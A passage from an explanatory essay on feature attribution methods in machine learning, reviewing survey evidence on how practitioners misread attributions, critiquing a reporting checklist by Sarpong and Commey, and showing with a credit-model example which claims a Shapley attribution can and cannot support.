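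Twenty of the 34 wanted to understand patterns in their data, as many as wanted to increase trust and slightly more than wanted to debug a model. So the business researchers are probably not unusual. Many people use these methods to try to answer a question about the world, and the word "effect" in the manual gives them no reason to think the methods are unsuited to it.

Most of the 34 were still satisfied, with 26 saying the explanations had helped significantly or moderately. But 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users. Eight hadn't checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model, or had assumed they were. In those cases, it is hard to tell whether the satisfaction reflects accurate explanations, because an explanation that matches what somebody expected can feel helpful even if it is wrong.

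Tests with actual readers are uncommon. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the 617 papers, and only four of the 34 people they surveyed had run one. They didn't include conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish more user studies. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues say that most evaluations of explanations rely on simplified tasks or stand-ins for real use, and that even the few more realistic ones tend to overestimate how useful the methods are.

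The business papers are therefore good evidence that trained readers misinterpret attributions, but weak evidence about why. Waldmann and Hagmayer's participants could distinguish between observing an event and producing it when they knew which had happened, so clearer wording might help. The survey of business papers can't confirm this, because it didn't compare researchers who were given clearer documentation with researchers who weren't.

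### A checklist, and its own wording

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that researchers should report with any attribution:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output; what counts as a feature and how the numbers are displayed; the reference |
| The method | How absent features are filled in; the path or the sampling of coalitions; which axioms hold; the approximation error |
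| The evidence | Whether scrambling the model or its training labels changes the attributions; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses that apply |

Much of the checklist overlaps with Pliatsika's card. The display item is a useful addition because it would require people to disclose when a chart shows absolute values rescaled to 100%. But unlike the card, the checklist has no entry for who is asking and why. It also has no entry for the sentence that the numbers are supposed to support, which is where the business papers went wrong.

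Sarpong and Commey list three sentences from published papers as causal misreadings: that a feature "caused" a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, and that the feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They say none of these claims is justified without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

That diagnosis fits the last sentence. The other two are about the model, and knowing more about the data would not make the one about a unit change correct. An extra square metre adds €2,000 to the small apartment's predicted price, whatever the history of the housing market, but the apartment's attribution for size is −€20,000. The sentence is correct only for a particular kind of model and a feature exactly one unit above its mean.

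The checklist can even reward this misreading. Sarpong and Commey recommend several faithfulness measures, including infidelity, which changes the input by random amounts, multiplies each change by the feature's attribution, and compares the total with the actual change in the output. Under this test, an extra square metre should lower the small apartment's price by €20,000. The exact Shapley value would therefore score badly even though it describes the model perfectly. Dividing the attribution by the distance from the mean first, as Ragodos and colleagues do, would fix the test in this case.

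Their one-line readings of attributions are mostly sound. For a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (1/2, 1/2) when the reference is (0, 0). Their reading is that the interaction is "split evenly". When the reference is (1, 0), integrated gradients gives (0, 1), which they read as "credit for changing x₂ only". Both readings are correct here, but Shapley values always split an interaction between two features evenly, while integrated gradients only happens to do so in this example. For x₁x₂², it divides the output into 1/3 and 2/3.

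Two of their other statements need correcting. In a sample report on a credit model, they list 1,000 training cases as the reference and then state that there is "no sampling error". The calculation is exact for those 1,000 cases, but if the training data contain more, a different 1,000 would give somewhat different numbers. They also take Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem to show that attribution methods must disagree. The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can't reliably predict how a model behaves near a case. Methods can fail at this and still agree with one another. For example, if a model has only one feature, all complete methods give the same attribution when they use the same reference.

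Even so, attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey sensibly advise checking whether the methods used the same output, features and reference before treating a difference in rankings as a conflict.

### What one attribution allows someone to say

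The refused applicant's low income has an attribution of −0.375, calculated exactly with the marginal version and all applicants as the reference. That attribution is enough to support the first three sentences below. The others may be true and are often what the applicant wants to know, but each needs further support.

| Sentence | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "The lender's model uses income." | The marginal version. Under the conditional version, a feature the model ignores can also get credit. |
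| "Averaged over both orders, adding her low income lowers the expected output by 0.375." | The same reference population, and an output of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. |
| "Her output is 0.25 below average: −0.375 for her income and +0.125 for her record." | The same settings, and agreement that Shapley's axioms are a fair way to divide joint effects. |
| "Compared with approved applicants, her low income accounts for the whole difference." | A new calculation with approved applicants as the reference, which gives −1 and 0. |
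| "With a high income and the same record, the model would have approved her." | A query to the model with that one input changed. |
| "If she earned more, the lender would approve her." | The same query, and good reason to think that her record would stay clean and the lender would keep its rule. |
| "Her low income makes her less likely to repay." | Causal evidence about borrowers, such as an experiment or a well-supported causal graph. |
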